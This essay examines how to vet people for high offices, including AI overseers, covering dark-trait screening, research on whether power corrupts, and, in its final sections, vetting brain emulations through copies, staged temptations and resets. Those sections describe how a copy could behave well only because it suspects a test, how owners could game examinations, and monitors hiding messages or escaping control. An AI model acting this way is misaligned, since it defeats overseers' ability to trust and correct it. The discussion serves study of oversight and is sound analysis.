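Althaus and Baumann argue that even a few malevolent leaders can do enormous harm. By "malevolent" they mean people with very high levels of at least some dark traits. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who killed millions of people and, on Althaus and Baumann's reading of the historical record, took pleasure in cruelty. They contrast these men with rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who also rose within autocratic systems but used their power much less destructively. A malevolent person who controlled a very advanced AI system might do more harm than Hitler, Stalin or Mao did.

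A handful of dictators is too few to establish how much personality matters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that war, political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in a leader who caused a catastrophe. Some broader evidence comes from democracies, though it concerns a far milder harm than mass murder. The University of Amsterdam's *Politicians’ dark personalities deepen political divisions* (2025) describes a study of more than 90 politicians in 40 national elections, which concluded that those with dark traits make voters more hostile to the other side.

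It would be valuable to recognise malevolent leaders early, but the most dangerous people probably never receive a diagnosis. Doctors usually diagnose a personality disorder when it has caused someone severe problems, or when a court has sent them for treatment. A callous person with good self-control avoids both. He also has reason to hide his character, and may present himself as a selfless public servant, as many dictators have. Researchers therefore learn about psychopathy largely from prisoners, who may be unlike the people a vetting officer most needs to find.

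Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people cannot manipulate. They think such tests could have helped even against Hitler, whom many people distrusted from the start. His critics had no objective evidence, so his supporters could dismiss their warnings as slander, and speaking out was dangerous. A test that everyone trusted would have made his character common knowledge. But this requires the public to accept bad news about a leader it likes, and Hitler's followers might well have called the test a fraud too.

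Screening could plausibly improve. Governments already run intrusive checks on applicants for security clearances, so a new test would have some precedent. It wouldn't have to be perfect or used everywhere. A few AI companies or government departments could use it as one piece of evidence among several and improve it as they learned from the results. Few researchers have tried to build tests for this purpose, so some easy improvements may remain.

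### Harder to fake but noisier

The main objection is that harder-to-fake measures also tend to be much noisier, so chance and irrelevant differences between people affect the results more. Psychologists have been trying to reduce faking for decades, so they may already have made the easy improvements. Althaus and Baumann themselves observe that the few personality tests that hide their purpose seem to have low validity.

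A noisy test may be a poor replacement for one that people can fake. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for an office and 100 of them are dangerous. Half of the dangerous applicants are careless and answer a questionnaire more or less truthfully, and the other half answer exactly as a harmless person would. The questionnaire flags 80% of the careless ones and 10% of everyone else. A second test, which nobody can fake, flags 30% of dangerous applicants and 20% of harmless ones.

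| | Questionnaire | Unfakeable test |
|---|---|---|
| Careless dangerous applicants who pass (of 50) | 10 | 35 |
| Careful dangerous applicants who pass (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Harmless applicants who pass (of 9,900) | 8,910 | 7,920 |
| Dangerous people among those who pass | 0.61% | 0.88% |

The questionnaire reduces the overall risk more than the unfakeable test does, even though it doesn't help detect the careful applicants. The unfakeable test catches some of them, but passing it lowers the odds that someone is dangerous by only 12.5%. An employer would need 18 such tests, with independent errors, to lower the odds tenfold. If failing any of them meant rejection, fewer than 2% of the harmless applicants would get through.

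A better test would have to be accurate and hard to fake. The most promising source of information is probably the people who have worked under a candidate. In the research Dolan describes, Machiavellianism explained more than a quarter of the variation in abusive treatment of employees, which implies a correlation above 0.5. No integrity test predicts misconduct that well when the misconduct is measured by something other than employees' own reports. Alexander Marbut, who led the research, said that peers and supervisors often don't see how bad the worst cases are, and recommended interviewing subordinates with an absolute guarantee of anonymity.

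The correlation probably exaggerates how well such interviews would work. The research relied heavily on subjective ratings, and an employee who hates a manager may describe both the manager's personality and their behaviour in the worst terms. Informants can also be too favourable, since a charming candidate may have fooled them and a powerful one may have bribed or frightened them. Long-serving Machiavellian leaders tended to be seen as more ethical, so a long and respected career is not very reassuring.

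Behavioural tests avoid the problem of biased witnesses. Some police forces secretly test their officers, for example by having someone hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer reports all of it. These tests work only if officers cannot tell them from ordinary work. Even the dice game would be easy to beat if students knew that a job depended on the result, because they could stop cheating. A patient person who wants great power also has good reason to report all the cash. To tempt that person, a test would have to offer something worth risking a career for, and doing that secretly would be expensive and hard to justify.

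Biological responses are harder to control. When people see a distressing picture, their pupils usually widen within two seconds, and they cannot easily prevent this. Small studies of prisoners and patients in secure hospitals have found a weaker response in men with some psychopathic traits. Brain scans might detect a lack of distress at other people's pain, or even pleasure in it. But most differences found so far are small. Researchers also need examples of dangerous people to develop a test, and if they use prisoners, the test may only work on the sort of psychopath who gets caught. And a weak response to a picture is poor evidence of how someone would use power, since a person can feel little for others and still treat them decently.

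### Who would control the test?

Whoever ran a trusted test of character would have great power. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths. Similarly, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. A party could also use the test honestly on its rivals and quietly excuse its own members.

Secrecy makes this abuse harder to prevent. A test that works only if candidates don't know what it measures must keep its methods secret, so outsiders can't check them for bias. The designers of a biological test could publish everything and let several independent laboratories repeat the measurement. But somebody would still have to choose the cutoff, and a ruling party could choose one that its own candidate passed.

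Like the polygraph, such a test would mostly exclude harmless people. In the example, 990 of the 1,035 applicants whom the questionnaire flags are harmless. Losing one job opportunity is a modest injury when many others are qualified, but being publicly labeled "malevolent" could ruin someone's life. Examiners could limit the damage by keeping results confidential and letting candidates challenge them. One could also object in principle to a biological test, because it would judge people for traits they did not choose and may never have acted on.

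Screening out too many people could also weaken the office. Landay and Harms suggest there may be an optimal level of psychopathic tendencies in a leader, because the boldness that comes with them helps people make hard decisions under uncertainty. An overseer may need some of that boldness to shut down a profitable AI system on incomplete evidence.

A perfect test for dark traits would still miss people who do harm for reasons they think are good. Kendall Myers spied for Cuba because he believed in its revolution. Maximilien Robespierre, whose admirers called him "the Incorruptible", helped lead the Terror in revolutionary France. Dark traits and extremism tend to go together, so screening for the traits would exclude some fanatics, but a kind and honest person can also hold a disastrous belief. An overseer who thought that a dangerous AI system was safe, or that it should replace human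 government, could pass every test of malevolence.

### Choosing by lot

Another response to self-selection is to choose officials by lot, as ancient Athens did for most public offices. Althaus and Baumann note that people chosen at random are as likely to be malevolent as the population they come from, which may be an improvement if fierce competition favours the ruthless. Random choice would do worse than a system that already selects well. In Sweden, for example, replacing mayors with randomly chosen citizens would give up the mayors' advantage in ability. The Athenians elected their generals, presumably because they did not want to leave military skill to chance.

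A compromise is to draw the officeholder by lot from a pool of people who have already shown they are competent. This would also make it harder to plan a career around capturing the office. Cuban intelligence could tell Myers to apply for a government job, but a lottery would have left the result to chance. If a foreign intelligence service placed one recruit in a pool of 50, the recruit would have a 2% chance of getting the post.

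The effect of a lottery depends on who is in the pool and whether the winner can refuse. A lottery among volunteers removes the advantage that ruthless people have in competing for the office, but it doesn't change who volunteers. If organisers put every qualified person in the pool but let the winner refuse, self-selection returns. Suppose 1% of the pool is dangerous, and all the dangerous people would accept the office but only 20% of the others would. About 4.8% of those who accept would then be dangerous, the same proportion as when dangerous people are five times as likely to apply. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would prevent this, but it might put a reluctant and inattentive person in charge of a task that needs constant care.

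Even a compulsory draw would leave the risk at 1%, ten times the limit in the earlier example of a high office, so the organisers would still have to vet the pool before drawing a name.

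## Does holding power change people?

Interviews, questionnaires and background checks usually examine people before they hold the power in question. If power changes how people behave, the results may soon be out of date.

More than a century ago, the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." If he was right, people on average behave worse once they have power, including many who behaved well before they had it.

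On a rival view, power reveals what people were already like. People with little power have to please others, so they hide their worse impulses and sometimes their better ones. Power removes that pressure. Decent people would then stay decent or become more generous, while callous people would become openly callous, so the gap between them would widen.

Others think power makes people respond more strongly to their situation. Someone with power hesitates less before pursuing whatever goal is most prominent at the time. The same person might behave well running a hospital where everyone talks about patients, but badly running a sales team where everyone talks about bonuses.

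If power reveals character, a good test of character is more valuable for more powerful offices. If power corrupts everyone by about the same amount, the most honest candidate will still be the most honest official, but only candidates who pass the test by a wide margin are safe. If the situation matters most, the design of the office may matter more than who holds it. All three views could be partly true.

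### Why power might change people

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers remotely in a simulated task. Half of the students had powers such as giving raises, cutting pay and transferring workers, while the others could only persuade. The students with powers relied on persuasion in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated the workers lower and were more likely to think that the workers were trying only because of outside pressures such as pay. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the students without powers.

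Using a raise to motivate someone isn't corrupt, since that is what the power is for. The managers' low opinion of their workers is more worrying. A manager who gets results by giving orders may conclude that the orders produced them, and think less of the people who did the work. But the experiment was small. If the two groups were equal in size, the coffee result means that 5 of 14 students wanted to meet a worker in one group and 11 of 14 in the other.

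MacLellan found no published replication, and ran a small pilot for an undergraduate thesis. Students used power in about one in 16 attempts when they were given powers, and in one in 12 when they weren't. MacLellan suggests that managers may now find blatant use of power less acceptable, but 28 attempts in total are far too few to show that.

Most later research has followed the approach-inhibition theory of power, which Dacher Keltner and two colleagues published in 2003. According to the theory, power makes people pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotions, think more automatically and act with less restraint, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats, feel more anxious, think more carefully and hold back. The theory therefore predicts that power makes people bolder, which may make an official quicker to stop a dangerous project but also quicker to give a contract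 to a friend.

Power may also make people less able or willing to see things from someone else's point of view, because they depend less on others and so have less need to understand them. In an experiment by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants drew an E on their foreheads. Those made to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it looked correct to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. But in an experiment MacLellan describes, people playing professors remembered more of an email exchange than people playing their students, perhaps because they felt more responsible for it.

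Flattery could corrupt an official's judgement even if their motives stayed the same. Subordinates have good reasons to praise the boss's ideas and keep quiet about mistakes. After several years, a sincere official may come to believe that critics are usually wrong and that they can ignore rules meant for less capable people. Neither the official nor an interviewer who asked about their intentions would notice any loss of integrity.

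The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary account in 2007. Among our ancestors, someone who sincerely promised to rule better than the current leader would have been more convincing than a liar. Someone who then used power to benefit themselves and their relatives would have left more descendants. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely mean to rule well but start serving themselves once they have power. This is hard to test, and many other stories about our ancestors would fit the same facts. If this account is true, even a perfect lie detector would not identify such people before they gained power, because they would be telling the truth about their intentions.

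### Experiments that give people power

Two studies from 2012 support the claims that power reveals character and that it makes people respond to their situation. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults, ran a laboratory experiment, and measured moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour among people with a strong one. Power seemed to make the first group less aware of the moral side of a decision and the second group more aware.

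In *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?*, Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012) ran three experiments in which they measured people's usual inclinations and then gave them more or less power. The powerful participants followed their inclinations more closely when judging other people, choosing charities and playing an economic game, but not when the researchers had first put a different idea into their minds. They concluded that power makes people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which may be a lifelong value or something they have just read.

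Later work suggests the same. SPSP, a society for personality and social psychologists, describes research in which power reduced cheating among people who had just been thinking unfavourably about cheating. A culture that keeps officials mindful of their duties might therefore produce some of the good conduct that people expect to come from character. That effect might end when an official changes jobs or new advisers arrive.

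These studies mostly concern what people do when they feel powerful, but Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students real control over other people's money. In their first experiment, they randomly made 162 business students leaders and gave each one either one follower or three. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower received 190. A leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' combined payment by 60. Some leaders could instead take an extra 150 points and reduce the followers' combined payment by 180.

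Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same game with 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows how many leaders took one of the selfish options. The figures for the earlier experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the later one are simple percentages.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
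| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with an extra option were more selfish in both experiments. Having more followers made a large difference in the first experiment and almost none in the second.

Neither experiment clearly shows that power changed anyone, because someone whose character stayed the same could still have behaved more selfishly in the more powerful role. The fourth option offered a bigger prize and may also have made taking 50 points look moderate. Leaders with three followers could spread the same loss among them, so that each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, and some leaders may have found that easier to justify.

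Giurge and colleagues also looked for a change in how leaders thought. After learning their role, but before dividing the money, the leaders took a standard test about moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain a fatal overdose. Those with three followers scored about half a standard deviation lower on principled reasoning, meaning they gave less weight to justice and the common good. This is better evidence of a change in the person, because the dilemmas had nothing to do with the game. But only some of the researchers' analyses found that weaker reasoning led to more selfish choices.

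A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Before learning who would lead, the student participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. All the leaders began with one follower. After five decisions, the researchers gave 72 of them two more followers, and after another five gave them the very selfish option as well. The other 96 kept the same limited power throughout.

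Of the leaders who gained power, 81% then took a selfish option at least once, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed the same. These percentages exclude the few people who had said at the start that selfishness was responsible. So most of the leaders who gained power broke a standard they had recently endorsed, but so did about half of the others.

The same experiment tested whether honest people resist the effects of power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire were less selfish at the start, but gaining power seemed to affect them as much as it affected other leaders. That contradicts the idea that good character protects people, though 168 leaders may be too few to detect a modest protective effect. Moral identity and honesty are also different traits, so DeCelles and colleagues could be right about moral identity and Bendahan and colleagues about honesty. Power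 had more effect on leaders with high testosterone, but a result from one group of business students is not enough to justify using it to screen officials.

Power can also make people more helpful. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or help someone when doing so would hurt their own reputation. Status here means being respected rather than being in control. This effect would be useful in an official who has to order an unpopular shutdown.

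### How reliable is the research?

The most common way to study power is to have people spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over somebody, which gives them no actual power. Giurge and colleagues warn that participants may also guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Even when the money and the followers are real, as in the leadership games, the power lasts for a few decisions and the sums are tiny compared with those a minister handles.

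Several well-known results have also failed to replicate. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment with the letter E in person and online, and estimated an odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the results are compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

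In another experiment from the same 2006 paper, participants read a sarcastic email and judged whether its recipient would notice the sarcasm. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the recipient knew what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations among 42 students, but 0.03 in a later replication with 2,969 people. The researchers preregistered the replication, publishing their plan in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of a database of replications, records it as a failure. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists another failed replication, of a study on how power affects people with mixed feelings.

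The field also has a problem with fraud. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who admitted in 2011 that he had invented data, co-wrote several papers on power. That does not prove that any particular paper used false data, but it makes independent checks more important than usual. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated one of these experiments with 295 people instead of 113. The experiment compared power over others with freedom from other people's influence. The original found that both made people more inclined to act, but the replication did not. The replication found some support for the claim that the two kinds of power affect stereotyping differently, but the effects were much smaller.

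Some researchers think the failed replications have a simpler explanation. In four experiments reported in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found that recalling an experience of power had less effect, or even the opposite effect, on people who found it hard to think of one. Someone who struggles to remember having power may end up feeling powerless, which might explain some of the failures. But if a few seconds of difficulty in remembering can reverse the effect, these experiments are a poor guide to how ten years in office changes people.

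*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the wider theory. This meta-analysis of 1,712 results from 813 samples and almost 270,000 people found good support for Keltner's predictions. Power was linked more strongly to boldness than a lack of power was to caution, and it seemed to affect behaviour mostly through emotions. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it magnifies what is already there. The research he reviewed links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

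Finding both good and bad effects fits the idea that power reveals character, but doesn't prove it. To test the idea, researchers have to measure people's character first, give some of them power, and check whether good and bad people then behave more differently from each other. The main predictions Sabey and colleagues tested were about averages. A meta-analysis also can't correct a weakness that most of its studies share, such as relying on brief feelings of power.

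Holding a powerful position may also have different effects from feeling powerful. *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results on how power relates to bold and cautious behaviour. Holding a powerful position made people bolder to the extent that it made them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more cautious. One plausible reason is that real positions come with duties, rivals and superiors. An experiment that creates only the feeling of power would miss this direct effect.

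The effect of power may also depend on whether anyone is watching. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, to test whether a temporary sense of power makes people more helpful, cooperative or generous. There was no significant effect overall. Power increased such behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what participants did, and seemed to reduce it by 0.37 when they couldn't, though the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

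That pattern would make vetting harder, since a candidate who knows someone is watching would show only the good effects of power. But the pattern rests on just 10 public results and 13 private ones, and the published data appear to contain errors. About 20 of the 106 listed effects fall outside their confidence intervals, often because a minus sign seems to be wrong. Five of these are among the 13 private results, so the harmful effect in private may be smaller than it looks or may not exist.

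Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that feeling powerful makes people bolder, but much weaker evidence that power makes the average person less moral. They don't establish how much good character protects anyone.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Studies of real officials avoid many of these problems but must account for selection effects, since people who are good at making money may be more likely to seek and win office.

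Close elections offer a way around this. A candidate who wins by 30 percentage points probably differs from the loser in many ways, such as wealth, fame and connections. If the margin is a few dozen votes, the result may depend on the weather or a late bus. Across many such elections, the people who barely win should be much like the people who barely lose, except that only the winners get the office. So

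effect of office ≈ average outcome for narrow winners − average outcome for narrow losers.

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers shows the effect of holding office only if candidates can't rig close results. It also measures that effect only for people who fight close elections, and they may differ from those who win easily.

The economists Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used this method in a 2014 study of Indian politicians. India has required candidates to declare their assets since 2003, so the researchers could compare asset growth among winners and runners-up who ran again at the next election. The winners' assets grew about 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, which would make them very roughly 15% to 25% richer after a five-year term. The difference remained in very close elections. It came mainly from politicians who became ministers, whose assets grew far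 faster than those of the runners-up.

These figures could be too low, because a corrupt politician can put money in a relative's name, or misleading, if the losers who ran again were unusual. Some of the gain may also be legitimate, since office can bring useful contacts and business opportunities. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that winning a seat in the British parliament almost doubled Conservative politicians' wealth at death but had no clear effect on Labour politicians' wealth. Much of the Conservatives' gain came from well-paid outside jobs.

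Even a perfect comparison of narrow winners and narrow losers would not show that office changes people's character. The losers may have been just as willing to enrich themselves but lacked the chance. A government estimating how much money an office-holder is likely to take may not care whether the willingness came before the office. This matters more to a vetting officer, because a good enough test could in principle have found a willingness that was already there.

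To tell whether holding office changes people or only gives them different opportunities, researchers need to put election winners and losers in the same situation afterwards. In a study published in 2016, Daniel Enemark and three colleagues recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play the same games for money. Those who had held office were more likely to return favours. This is unusually good evidence that holding office changes how people behave outside it.

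The change can be good or bad, depending on the favour. Returning favours helps politicians keep promises and make compromises, but feeling obliged to return them also makes an official easier to bribe. A candidate who has never held office might not yet feel that obligation.

Some of the changes that come with holding power may be gradual. The economists Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci compared Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won or narrowly lost another term. Towns that kept their mayor got worse results when they bought goods and services from private firms. Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors and local firms may learn to collude over time. If so, the danger comes partly from relationships that form only after a person takes office.

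Long-serving officials can also behave worse because their incentives have changed. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns to show that mayors who could run for re-election stole 27% less than mayors who could not. A mayor might start stealing in a final term without having become greedier. Simply comparing first-term and second-term officials would not distinguish this from corruption by power, and would be little help in judging whether term limits are a good idea.

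### Testing people who do not have power yet

If power changes everyone slightly, even a very good test can fail to keep abuse rare. Suppose that the tendency to abuse an office follows a bell curve, and that 1% of candidates would abuse it if power had no effect on them. A test identifies all of them, and the government rejects them. If holding the office then moves everyone half a standard deviation towards abuse, about 2.4% of the people who passed will abuse it. That is 24 times the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a high office, even though the test made no mistakes about how people would have behaved without power.

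In this example, the government could solve the problem by accepting only people who are far from the cutoff. That works if power affects everyone about equally and the test can measure small differences among honest people. It fails if power affects some people much more than others for reasons the test doesn't measure. For example, an official may change because of whom they meet in office, which crisis they face first, or how many of their advisers are willing to disagree with them.

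The most useful evidence about a candidate probably comes from times when they already had some power. Former subordinates may know whether a manager became less willing to listen after a promotion, and spending records may show whether the manager's standards slipped. An investigator should look for changes over time as well as average conduct, since a candidate who behaved worse after each promotion is a bad choice for a bigger one. But most candidates have held only modest power, under superiors who could dismiss them. A department head's good record shows how they behave when a minister can overrule them, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would behave as the minister.

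Governments could learn more about candidates by giving them power in stages. A probationary period would catch people who change quickly or can't resist small temptations. It would be less likely to catch a patient schemer, or someone like Aldrich Ames, who turned to spying late in his career.

No trial can fully show how people would behave with power that nobody can take away, because the examiner can still end a candidate's career. A trial shows how people behave while they answer to someone else, so its results are most useful for offices whose holders will also answer to someone.

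## Would an emulated person be easier to vet?

No examiner can safely give a candidate absolute power just to see what they do with it. If the candidate were an emulation, the examiner could give that power to a copy in a simulated world, let it believe the world was real, and switch it off afterwards. Nobody has emulated a human being, but doing so would remove several limits on what examiners can discover.

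*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is mostly about "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, but it also outlines a short procedure that might produce emulations with trusted motives. Each step addresses a weakness of ordinary vetting.

1. Save the emulation's state, meaning a complete record of the software at one moment. Human candidates go on changing after their interviews, but a saved state stays as it was.
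2. Put copies of that state through exhaustive psychological tests. A human remembers earlier tests and can learn from them. Every copy starts without any memory of what examiners asked the others.
3. Put more copies in staged situations, such as a bribe, a threat or a chance to seize control. Most human candidates have never faced a serious temptation, so nobody knows how they would respond.
4. Observe the software while the copies think. An interviewer has only the candidate's words and manner, and a polygraph examiner has only sweat, breath and blood pressure.
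5. Put fresh copies of the tested state to work, and replace each one with another fresh copy before experience changes its values. An agency cannot return a human official to the day they passed their background check.

### What thousands of tests could miss

An examiner could use copies of a single candidate to run the 3,000 or so trials needed to show that the risk of betrayal is below 0.1%. But if the software is deterministic, copies that start from the same state and have the same experiences will behave identically, so repeating one test gives the examiner no new information. The tests have to differ, and even then they are informative only about situations like the ones the examiner thought of.

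Bribes are easy to stage, but it would be much harder to stage a case like that of Benjamin Bishop, a loyal contractor who slowly fell in love with someone who wanted secrets. That test might need months of simulated life and a convincing lover. A gradual religious or political conversion would also be hard to stage, because the examiners would need to know which arguments might eventually persuade the candidate.

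The copies may also suspect they are being tested. Anyone who agreed to this vetting would know about it before the scan, so all their copies would know too. Suppose examiners run 3,000 tests and one real posting, and the copies know this but can't tell which they are in. Each copy should then think the odds are 3,000 to 1 that it is being tested. A copy that wanted to abuse its power would have good reason to behave well every time, so examiners could learn little about its motives from its good behaviour.

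That uncertainty could still be useful, because it might also deter the copy that really holds the office. But the deterrent would fail if the copy found a reliable sign that its situation was real, such as a news event too detailed for anyone to have invented. Examiners have an advantage over police forces that secretly test their officers, because if a copy sees through a staged scene, they can find out what gave the scene away, fix it, and try again with a copy that doesn't remember the first test.

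A copy that only pretends to be loyal should differ somewhere in its software from one that is loyal. But engineers could reproduce a brain's activity without knowing which parts of it make the person loyal. They would have to learn that by comparing copies that took a bribe with copies that refused it. This would provide much better data than the game-show clips that researchers use to train lie detectors, because examiners would know exactly what each copy did. The pattern they found might still apply only to that kind of bribe, or only to that person.

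### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose a government needs two officials to approve a dangerous order, and 1% of candidates would abuse the power. If it appoints two unrelated people, the chance that both would abuse it is about 1 in 10,000. If it appoints two copies of one person, the chance is about 1 in 100, because the second copy will probably have whatever fault the first has.

If each official has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy, about ten of 1,000 separately chosen officials would be untrustworthy, and the other 990 might notice and stop them. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that all of them are trustworthy and a 1% chance that none are. The expected number of bad officials is the same, but if the copies are untrustworthy, nobody is left to report them. Testing can make that less likely, but every copy will have any flaw that the tests miss.

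### Replacing copies before they change

How much resetting helps depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose a copy's tendency to betray its trust starts at zero and grows steadily with the time since its saved state. Over a term of length T, replacing the copy at intervals of length t multiplies the total risk by about

t / T.

Weekly replacement would reduce risk far more than any method of vetting humans does. If the risk over ten years would have been 10%, weekly replacement would reduce it to about 0.02%, well below the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a high office.

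However, resetting does not fix a weakness that was there from the start, and could make it easier to exploit. A human official who has turned away one con artist will be warier of the next, but a copy that forgets everything each week never becomes warier, so an attacker can keep trying new approaches. An attacker who tries once a week, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once within ten years.

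Forgetting would also make the copies worse at their work. A person who oversees AI systems needs to learn how the latest ones behave, which may take months. Written notes would preserve some of that knowledge, but a copy could also use them to pass on a grievance. Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned what a task requires. But the new state belongs to a slightly different person, so the examiners would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

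Ideally, a copy could keep its new knowledge and have its old values restored, but the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this is practical. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that the values in a large mind may be hard to separate from the rest of it, and that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may also be impossible to merge, while a single version that does every job will be worse at each of them than a specialist. Because evolution has already fitted people to work in loyal teams, Hanson suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

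Hanson mainly disputes Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would come to dominate the economy, and thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation more cheaply. A government filling one office could accept a less inventive worker, but it could not easily accept one who never learns, or rely on a contract with an official whom nobody can overrule.

### Running fast and alone

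An emulation might run much faster than a human brain. At 100 times normal speed, it would experience ten years in office as a thousand years, and an hour's wait for a human colleague's answer would feel like four days. It could get quicker answers from other emulations, but if these were all copies of itself, it would hear its own opinions repeated.

Nobody has lived as a sped-up emulation, so the original person's record is a poor guide to how they would cope. Someone who was patient and open to criticism in an ordinary office might become contemptuous of people who seem to take days to finish a sentence. Examiners could test copies under the same conditions, or run the emulation at normal speed. Normal speed would be safer, but would give up much of the emulation's advantage in supervising machines that act faster than people do.

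### Who controls the hardware?

An emulation's good character may not matter if someone else controls the computers it runs on. That person could change its saved state after the tests, show it false reports, or pause it whenever it was about to object. Cryptography could help outsiders check that the working copy is identical to the one that passed, but it would not show whether the reports that copy receives are true.

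An owner could also cheat without editing the state that examiners see. Suppose an outside examination catches 80% of disloyal states, as the earlier cashier test caught 80% of thieves. An owner could prepare 20 versions of an emulation that all secretly serve the owner, run the examination on each in private, and submit one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 99%. The examiners would therefore need to control which states exist, or at least know how many the owner had tried.

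Shulman recognises how much power this would give an owner. Copies of one saved state could fill an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. A dictator who worried that human soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd could instead find out beforehand which emulated soldiers would fire, and copy those.

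Shulman proposes making such a system safe among rivals by using joint teams of monitors, with copies from each side. They would run inside a program whose code everyone can read, and each side could check what its monitors were seeing. Any monitor could alert the outside world, but only in short public messages, so that it would be hard to hide other information in them. Regular resets would stop the monitors from carrying secrets back to their own side. This arrangement would reduce the need to trust any one owner, as long as the sides really are rivals and somebody can verify the hardware. The engineers who build and guard the machines would still be human, and the government would have to vet them in the usual ways.

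### Making a trusted mind more capable

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers starting with a mind that already has acceptable human motives and enhancing its abilities, which he calls augmentation. This avoids having to specify good values from scratch, but the enhancement may damage the motives, and the enhanced mind may be too clever for anyone to notice the damage. Bostrom suggests enhancing only a few copies at first and having the unenhanced ones check them for signs of change before going further.

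That precaution would work best if the changes were small, since the examiners would have to understand the mind they were examining. Even if an enhancement didn't change someone's motives, it could change how they acted on them. A candidate may be honest partly because they expect to be caught lying, and a much more intelligent version of them might correctly expect to get away with it.

Early emulations may not begin with the motives of a carefully chosen person. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman warns that they might be more like amnesiacs with brain damage, whom engineers have gradually altered to make them more productive. Companies and countries would be tempted to use them anyway, because waiting for something better could mean losing an enormous competitive advantage. Shulman proposes having them work on developing trustworthy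 emulations while humans watch for escape or sabotage.

Shulman argues that this could greatly speed up the research, though supervision would limit the gain. Suppose the emulations work 100 times as fast as people, and people need one hour to check work that would have taken them 20 hours. The emulations finish in 12 minutes, so the work and the checking together take 72 minutes, which is about 17 times as fast as people doing the work themselves. Even with faster emulations, the speedup can't exceed 20 times unless the checking gets faster too. Hurrying the checks would be risky, because an untrustworthy emulation could hide a flaw in the software meant to make its successors trustworthy.

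### Would the tests wrong the copies?

If an emulation has experiences like a human's, Shulman's method involves deceiving, confining and destroying thousands of people. Bradley and Saad illustrate this in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with Emma, a fictional emulation made by blending the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers trick her into thinking she has escaped, offer her fake chances to exterminate her enemies, and watch how she copes with betrayal and bereavement. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again.

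Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs Emma. Some, such as brainwashing, come from reshaping her values, and an examiner who only selected among existing people could avoid those. Deception, surveillance, confinement and destruction are harder to avoid, because the tests rely on them. Keeping backups instead of deleting the copies would not solve the problem. Somebody would have to decide which versions to keep and make sure nobody ever destroyed them, and the makers would still have created people for use in experiments.

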